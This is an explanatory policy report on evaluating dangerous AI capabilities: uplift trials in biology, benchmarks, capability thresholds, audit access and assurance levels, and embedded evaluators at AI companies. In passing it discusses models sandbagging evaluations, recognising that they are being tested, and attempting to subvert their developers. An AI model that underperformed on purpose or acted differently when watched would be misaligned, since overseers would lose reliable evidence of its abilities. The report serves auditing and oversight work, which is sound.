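**The comparison group.** Imagine that security students each get a day to break into a simulated company network. Five per cent succeed with ordinary hacking tools and a search engine, 20 per cent with last year's model and 24 per cent with the new one. The new model's uplift is 19 percentage points over ordinary tools but only four over last year's model. The smaller figure is relevant if criminals already have the older model. But a developer that always compared its new model with the previous one could report a small uplift every year while the total grew very large,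 which one of the researchers called a "boiling frog" problem.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal gangs as study participants, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and face different constraints. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little help from one, but could get much more after six months of practice.

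An uplift study can cover only a few routes to a harmful result, because researchers could not supervise or score participants who freely chose their own methods. Participants who show no uplift on one route might still have shown it on another.

Researchers can measure the outcome by counting finished projects or by recording how far each person got. Finished projects are closer to the harm, but counting them provides little information if almost nobody finishes.

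### What the NIST draft has to settle

SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift that NIST published in November 2026, deals with studies of this kind. Anyone who wants to comment can compare it with the practical problems that Paskov and colleagues collected, and with the remedies that the researchers suggested:

- **The model changes during the study.** A company may update a model without notice, so that early and late participants use different systems. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version until the study ends.
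- **The comparison group uses AI anyway.** Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops and block websites. They can also offer an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.
- **Participants know which group they are in.** A person who expects AI to help may try harder. Researchers can at least keep this information from the staff who assess the results.
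- **Reports leave out the method.** One researcher complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. A standard could require this information even when the task itself has to stay secret.
- **Results become out of date.** Repeating a trial on a new model means recruiting new people. A standard could specify which later changes to the model or its users make a new trial necessary.

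*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more detailed advice. Its 33 guidelines, each with a rationale and instructions, are based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

None of this guidance can determine how much uplift is too much, because that depends on how much harm could follow and how much the safeguards would cost.

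### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that used harmless materials to model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

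Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use such models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

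Four of the 77 people with AI achieved this (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), but chance could plausibly explain that difference too (P = 0.059). The difference was larger among people who kept to the study plan (79.7 per cent compared with 62.5 per cent, P = 0.025). That P-value overstates the strength of the evidence, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

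The AI appears more helpful when partial progress is counted. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished the tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This figure cannot be multiplied by itself to estimate the effect on a project with several tasks. For the three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

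The participants' records suggest why the help was limited. Language models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

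### How much the trial can rule out

The difference between the groups is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points. From the number of people in each group, its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points,

which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −9 to +6 points. A method based on Wilson's formula gives −10 to +7. The trial is therefore compatible with AI having made novices much less successful, and also with AI having roughly doubled their success rate. The paper's interval for the ratio between the two groups is similarly wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

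Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8 per cent of participants would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which were also too high, so expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Given the low rates in the trial, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

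An evaluator can estimate the necessary size in advance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per cent, with the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 137 people.

A slightly more exact formula gives 140. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent chance of detection. Testing only for an improvement, as the trial did, would require about 110 people per group. Halving the difference to be detected, to a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, would increase the number needed to about 435 per group, or 870 in total.

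### Why the result does not clear the models of 2026

Most of the models in the trial were older than GPT-5, which participants received only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. The trial therefore provides little evidence even about the models available by the end of that summer. Participants got stuck assembling DNA partly because the models gave them wrong sequences, so a later model that makes fewer such mistakes could help with that step. According to Hong and colleagues, newer systems built for biology already make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis.

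Users can also improve. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to spot a problem. But more practice might not have helped much, since participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Other features of the trial could make the real danger smaller than its results suggest. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and participants did the tasks separately. A person working alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project. Neither set of differences shows how much uplift a 2026 model would give. A developer that cited this trial as evidence that its 2026 model is safe would be assuming that model improvements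 since the trial make no difference to novices, which the trial cannot test.

### DualChem as a cheaper proxy

Participants in the trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Few evaluators could run a trial of that size for every new model. A set of written questions takes far less work to repeat, and the NIST centre has helped to develop one for chemistry.

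FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a 600-question benchmark from Scale AI. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. DualChem asks realistic questions in areas such as molecular design and synthesis whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

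Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The models often differed from the experts on how dangerous a question was. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's research lead had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

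No person takes part in the benchmark, although FedScoop reports that it is meant to measure how much AI models assist a person in chemistry. It measures how accurately a model answers questions and whether it refuses them, but not whether a novice could use the answers or could have found them in a library. The laboratory trial is a good reason for caution in judging danger from these results, because the models in it had done well on biology benchmarks and still had no clear effect on how many novices finished.

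Scale has kept the questions private, so outsiders can't check whether they represent dangerous chemistry. The company sells evaluation services and hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has an interest in governments relying on such tests.

Still, a benchmark can help evaluators decide when to pay for a trial. If a trial finds little uplift from a model that scores 50 per cent on DualChem, evaluators could run the benchmark on each later model and repeat the trial when one scores, say, 65 per cent. The benchmark would only have to detect a substantial change in the models, which is much easier than predicting what people can do with them.

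### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It is "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with basic relevant training who want to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, OpenAI can't make a new model look harmless by comparing it with last year's. But the baseline gets harder to apply each year, as people without experience of modern AI become harder to find.

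Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for significant help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones that could do much more damage. Both companies thus distinguish between giving more people access to known dangers and creating new ones. The laboratory trial is relevant to High and CB-1 because its participants were novices following a known process. It provides almost no evidence about Critical or CB-2, because assessing those would require tests with experts.

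These definitions contain no number that an auditor could compare with a trial result, so an auditor cannot tell whether a rise from 5 to 10 per cent counts as "meaningful" help. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), which commented on NIST's first draft about misuse, had already argued that developers need more specific recommendations on risk thresholds and on threat profiles, which describe likely attackers.

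### Who has to prove what

Suppose a policy does set a numerical threshold, and requires safeguards if AI raises the success rate of novices by at least five percentage points. If a study's whole confidence interval is above five points, the study has shown that the model crosses the threshold. If the whole interval is below five points, the study has ruled this out. If the interval includes five points, the result is inconclusive.

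The laboratory trial's interval runs from −10 to +7 points, so the trial neither shows that a five-point limit was crossed nor rules it out. For a ten-point limit, the trial would count as ruling out a crossing, but only for the models, novices and tasks it tested. The verdict can also depend on whether the rule uses a difference or a ratio. If the limit is a doubling of the success rate, the trial doesn't rule out a crossing, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

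The burden of proof matters when the result is "neither". If a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before the developer must act, the developer benefits from small studies, because their intervals are wide and rarely settle the question. If the developer has to rule the danger out, a small study is unlikely to do so, and the developer has reason to pay for a larger one.

Under the second rule, a trial of this size would often fail to show that a harmless model is below the limit. If 5 per cent of novices succeed with or without AI, a study needs about 300 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a five-point rise. Even that study would cover only the routes it tested. A developer could never prove that a model gives no dangerous help by any route, so a rule that demanded such proof would treat every model as dangerous.

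Developers have sometimes accepted part of this burden. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards under an earlier version of its thresholds. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for previous models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

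This kind of precaution is easiest to defend when the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the possible harm. Even so, filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some students and researchers. At the Critical level, a false alarm can do much more damage because it may halt development, so developers will have more reason to demand positive proof.

On balance, the developer should bear the burden of proof. It controls access to the model and can pay for the studies, while outsiders often don't know enough to prove a danger. For developers to be able to meet this burden, a standard would have to name the routes they must test and the largest acceptable uplift and probability of error. An auditor could then check whether the developer had met it. Without those details, the auditor would have to decide how much danger is tolerable, which is a decision for a government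 or at least for a published policy.

### What would justify 20 per cent?

In the invented case, the danger rises steadily with the score and does not jump at the 20 per cent threshold. An attacker who used the model against 100 networks like those in the test would expect to break into 17 at the developer's measured score and 20 at the threshold. The extra three break-ins would be no worse than the first 17. The auditor should therefore ask the developer how it chose the threshold.

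One possible answer compares the harm that safeguards would prevent with their cost. Assume that criminals would use the model in 1,000 attempted intrusions a year, that each success costs the victim $100,000, and that the same criminals would succeed 5 per cent of the time without the model. Safeguards would cost $7.5 million a year and make half of the attempts go ahead without the model. If *p* is the model's success rate, the safeguards pay for themselves when

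500 × (*p* − 0.05) × $100,000 = $7.5 million,

which gives *p* = 20 per cent.

The number is only as good as the assumptions, and small changes to them move it a long way:

| Changed assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 2,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000 | 12.5% |
| Success against real networks is half the test score | 40% |
| Criminals can already use a free model that succeeds 15 per cent of the time | 30% |

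With 2,000 attempts, the developer's model would already be over the limit at 17 per cent. The last row is the most disputable because it counts only the harm the new model adds, so the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a capable model without safeguards. A developer may find that fair, because its own restraint would prevent less harm. But if every developer reasoned this way, the thresholds would rise as the danger grew.

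The calculation also leaves out rare disasters. An average loss of $100,000 is a poor measure of the harm from an intrusion that cuts off a hospital's electricity. The model broke into none of the 20 industrial networks in the test. For such harms, the developer would do better to set a separate, much lower threshold for industrial networks than to include them in an overall score.

The auditor should also check when the developer chose 20 per cent. A threshold set before testing the model is more credible than one set after seeing a score of 17. If the developer cannot give a reason for the threshold, the auditor can still report whether the model reached it, but cannot treat a lower score as evidence that the model is safe to release.

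## What auditors may see and who may audit

A developer that can justify its threshold still has to let someone check that the model stays below it. With only the announcement and the public version of the model, the auditor in the invented case could not even confirm the developer's count of 34 successes. Buyers and regulators also need a reason to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for money, access and permission to publish.

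### Six kinds of access

Testers have "black-box" access when they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With "white-box" access they can examine everything inside it, and with "grey-box" access only part of it. Auditors may also need records and conversations with staff. In the invented case, each kind of access would help with a different part of the claim:

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would stay open |
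|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the product on sale can break into a particular network | Whether a failure reflects inability or a refusal |
| Version without safeguards | How many tasks the model solves when it doesn't refuse | Whether it holds back or needs better tools |
| Transcripts and logs | Whether the count of 34 is right and how the model solved each task | Runs missing from the logs |
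| Model internals | Whether brief training raises the score, and whether internal activity suggests that the model recognises the test | Whether a higher score reflects hidden ability or new learning |
| Training records | Whether the tasks were in the training data, and which other versions exist | Data and training runs that the developer left out |
| Staff | Whether people followed the written procedure and which results they discarded | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to tell |

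An auditor can disprove the developer's claim with very little access. If the model solves 50 of the 200 tasks through the public interface, it is above the threshold on those tasks, whatever the developer's records show. Supporting the claim takes much more access, because each kind of access the developer withholds leaves another reason the score might be too low.

Internal documents can change how an auditor reads a published figure. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR received internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of another report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text.

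*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which such access made a difference. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR could not have discovered this by testing the model from outside.

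Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### What each assurance level supports

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At a higher level, the auditor checks more and takes less on trust. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor can also conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor. The cost estimates are very uncertain:

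| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
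| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, computing records, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At **AAL-1**, the auditor tests one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. In the invented case, this would be enough to rerun the 200 tasks on a version without refusals and to notice an obvious conflict between the results and the developer's documents. The auditor could miss an ability that appears only with sophisticated elicitation. A conclusion that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability therefore depends heavily on how good the testing was.

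At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence, reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations and looks for sandbagging. The audit could reveal that the developer ran the 200 tasks three times and reported only the lowest score. The auditor assumes that the sampled records are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a secret training run could go unnoticed.

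At **AAL-3**, the audit covers all of the company's activities, and the auditor can follow major decisions as staff make them. The auditor could use compute accounting, which tracks what the company used its chips for, to discover that the company had secretly trained a stronger version of the model for network intrusion. Very sophisticated deception could still succeed, for example if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

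At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that a company with large resources is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even this level can't rule out a completely new method of evasion.

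In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, that AAL-2 was possible by mid-year with enough investment, and that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Even an AAL-4 auditor could not judge the developer's claim without an agreed definition of a solved task.

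### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

An audit has little value if it tests a version of a model that nobody uses, as early outside tests did. According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR grew, would have had to test the final deployed version of GPT-4 and do its own further training to reach a reliable judgement. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions and final release candidates of its later model o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

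The most direct check compares the models' weights, the numbers that training produced. A short program can turn a file of weights into a code called a hash, and changing even one weight will almost certainly produce a different hash. The auditor can compare the hash of the tested file with the hash of the file on the developer's servers, but needs access to those servers or has to trust the developer to report the right hash. Storing the weights at lower precision also changes the hash, though the model may behave almost identically.

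An auditor without the weights can compare the two models' answers. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures for this purpose. Suppose the auditor asks each model 1,000 times to name a colour. The tested model answers "blue" 300 times and the one on sale 380 times. The difference is eight percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 points,

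so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The developer may have changed the model, or only the hidden instructions that accompany each request. If the answers had matched, the auditor still could not rule out extra training that affected only intrusion skills. The comparison should therefore include questions about networks that the public version is willing to answer.

A product can change even when its model's weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call changes to the surrounding system "configuration drift", such as a new tool, a looser filter or a rule that sends some requests to another model. An auditor would have to record these settings as well as the hash of the weights.

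A later change invalidates only some findings. The tested version solved 34 of the 200 tasks, and that remains true whatever the developer changes. A finding about the ability of the model on sale should lapse when the developer changes the weights or adds a tool that could help with intrusion, until the auditor repeats the test. If the developer loosens a filter, any finding about safeguards lapses, but the capability finding stands. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review the system after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor its everyday behaviour automatically.

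### Who chooses, pays, dismisses and publishes

An auditor is independent if the audited company can't reward a favourable conclusion or punish an unfavourable one. A company can do either if it chooses the auditor, pays the fee, can end the contract or decides what the public may read. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

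Letting developers choose their auditors can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five competent firms would get scores of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25 per cent from the same model because they use different harnesses. A developer that knew the firms' methods from earlier audits could hire the first one and stay well below a threshold of 20 per cent. If an outside body picked the firm at random, the model would have a three-in-five chance of reaching the threshold.

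Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to accept standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm. Staff who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. An oversight body would receive the complete reports and could inspect the audit itself.

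### Competence and accreditation

A fully independent auditor can still miss a dangerous ability. In product testing, an accreditation body examines whether a laboratory has the staff, equipment and methods for a particular kind of test. Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, and bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065. NIST accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. Such a program needs a reasonably settled test method to examine, and intrusion tests do not have one.

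Proficiency tests could begin sooner. In a proficiency test, an organiser gives the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. A common score is

z = (reported result − reference value) / σ,

where σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. Scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, and scores of −3 or below, or 3 or above, are unsatisfactory. If the best-established result for a model were 22 per cent, with σ set at two points, an auditor who reported 17 per cent would score −2.5, which the usual convention treats as questionable.

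An organiser could also test auditors on models with a hidden ability that the organiser already knows about. Taylor and colleagues did this in their sandbagging experiment, and the auditing team misclassified most of the models. A buyer would learn more from such a result than from a list of the team's qualifications.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties, so a firm could qualify for cyber tests without being competent in biology. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US listed companies. The new body could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

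### The clearinghouse proposal

Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would put accreditation, funding and the choice of auditor in the hands of one body. The clearinghouse would be federal, but private firms would do the audits. It would:

1. oversee the auditing firms;
2. accredit them against minimum standards;
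3. finance audits through fees from companies that opt in;
4. assign an auditor to each audit.

Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with other industries. Parents would not rely on a toy manufacturer's own safety certificate, and drug companies cannot certify their own medicines, but safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developers or by assessors the developers chose. The authors prefer private auditors under federal oversight to direct testing by an agency because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

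That argument also raises a doubt about the clearinghouse, which, as a federal body, could come under the same political pressure. The fees are another weakness, because a company that opted in voluntarily could presumably opt out after a harsh audit, unless buyers or insurers insisted on participation. Still, assignment by a neutral body would remove the distortion in the example of the five firms, which disclosure rules alone would not do.

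### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, the signatories of the White House accord also agreed to work with independent auditors.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant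 business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which began in October, goes further than the others. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at the company. Evaluators in the first tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access.

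OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
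|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, transcripts, selected tests and safety documents |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the employees and can withhold information | OpenAI approves Transluce's team and decides on requests for more access |
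| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

At OpenAI, METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself says the planned scope is narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says Goodfire's work looks like contract work.

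Under its rules on conversations with employees, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

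Employees also have to feel free to talk, because an auditor who interviews frightened staff will learn less. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and a spokesperson accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describe former colleagues as afraid to speak.

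Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The best evidence is Transluce's description of its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms protect Transluce better than many confidential contracts do.

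The pilots are nevertheless closer to audits than most earlier outside tests were. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results.

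### Security, trade secrets and delay

Every outsider with access to a model or its training records gives thieves another target. The auditor METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, could also let an auditor run tests without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. NIST says its centre has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined.

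Trade secrets are harder to protect without weakening the report, because details of training and computing can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging risk. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Companies already share secrets during mergers, when a "clean team" sees the other firm's data but takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. The same arrangement would protect secrets within an audit, but outside readers may still see the auditor's conclusion without the evidence for it. The auditor should at least be free to say that a redaction has weakened the public case for a finding, as Apollo and Transluce can.

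An AAL-2 audit takes months, which is a problem for any developer that wants to release a model soon. Auditors can reduce the delay by examining governance on a separate schedule and testing earlier versions during training, so that only the final checks remain before release. Too little time can also weaken an audit. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

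### The NIST centre as an evaluator

The government could avoid some conflicts of interest by testing models itself. The NIST centre, CAISI, does this through voluntary agreements with developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British institutes with improvements to OpenAI's systems. The centre can test models that anyone can download, such as China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, without the developer's consent, but it needs consent to test American companies' unreleased models.

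The U.S. centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate, if the centre did nothing else. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers, but it also prevents buyers from using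 the findings.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a similar account from The Information, which cited a White House official. According to that account, three senior officials were to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The sources are all anonymous, but they come from different sides and broadly agree. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

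The centre still publishes advice, so its silence is more about test results than methods. In October, it helped write the practices on control incidents, which recommend that companies work with independent auditors to assess their controls and monitoring (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). On 24 November, after the Associated Press report, NIST released the centre's draft on uplift for public comment.

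No developer pays the centre or can dismiss its staff, which is an advantage for an evaluator. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and on the administration for its budget, leadership and permission to publish. For now, it is better placed to write test methods and organise proficiency tests than to serve as the country's main auditor, because the first two tasks need less money and outsiders can check the results.

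### The access needed for the 200 tasks

The logs and the scoring script would let the auditor confirm the count of 34. To find out whether the developer had discarded a higher score, the auditor would also need records of all computing jobs and private interviews with the staff who ran the test. An AAL-2 audit could provide most of this.

The auditor might need only a version of the model without safeguards and enough money for a better harness to reject the claim about capability. If the threshold refers to these 200 tasks, 40 genuine successes would be enough. If it refers to similar tasks in general, the auditor would need 53 successes for the whole 95 per cent interval to lie above 20 per cent, using the simple formula for independent tasks.

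Supporting the claim would require the most access. The auditor would have to train a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks, search the training records for signs of a stronger version, and check that the tested weights are the ones on sale. The best score would also have to be 30 or lower for the whole interval to lie below the threshold. If it were between 31 and 52, the auditor could not decide the general claim with so few test tasks, however much access the developer had granted.

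## How regulators and developers can use federal guidance

An auditor's finding about the 200 tasks affects the developer only if a contract, a law or a public promise attaches a consequence to it. NIST's guidance is advisory, so it can't do that on its own. But buyers, legislators and judges can give it force, and so can a developer that promises to follow it. Each needs a different degree of precision from the guidance.

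### From "should" to "shall"

In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement, and an assessor can fail a product only for not meeting a requirement. Practice 3.2 of NIST's AI 800-2 advises evaluators to "consider reporting" the result for each task, so a developer that briefly considers this and decides against it has followed the advice. If a legislator changed the phrase to "shall report", someone would have to decide whether the developer may withhold tasks that would help attackers, and who receives the rest.

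| Route | How precise the text must be | What happens if a developer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by the developer | Loose advice is workable, because the developer interprets it | Lost trust, or a claim that the developer misled people |
| Purchasing condition | The seller must be able to price it and the buyer to check it | Loss of the contract, damages, penalties for false statements |
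| Reference in a statute or rule | Anyone must be able to tell compliance from a breach | A fine or an order |
| Legal defence or presumption | A judge must be able to tell who has conformed | Loss of the protection, which is not itself an offence |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Any relevant text can help | A stronger case for negligence |

A developer's promise to follow federal guidance can have legal effects even if the guidance itself has none. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had reported its 17 per cent result with a confidence interval and a description of the harness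 could more easily show good faith than one that had announced only that its model was safe.

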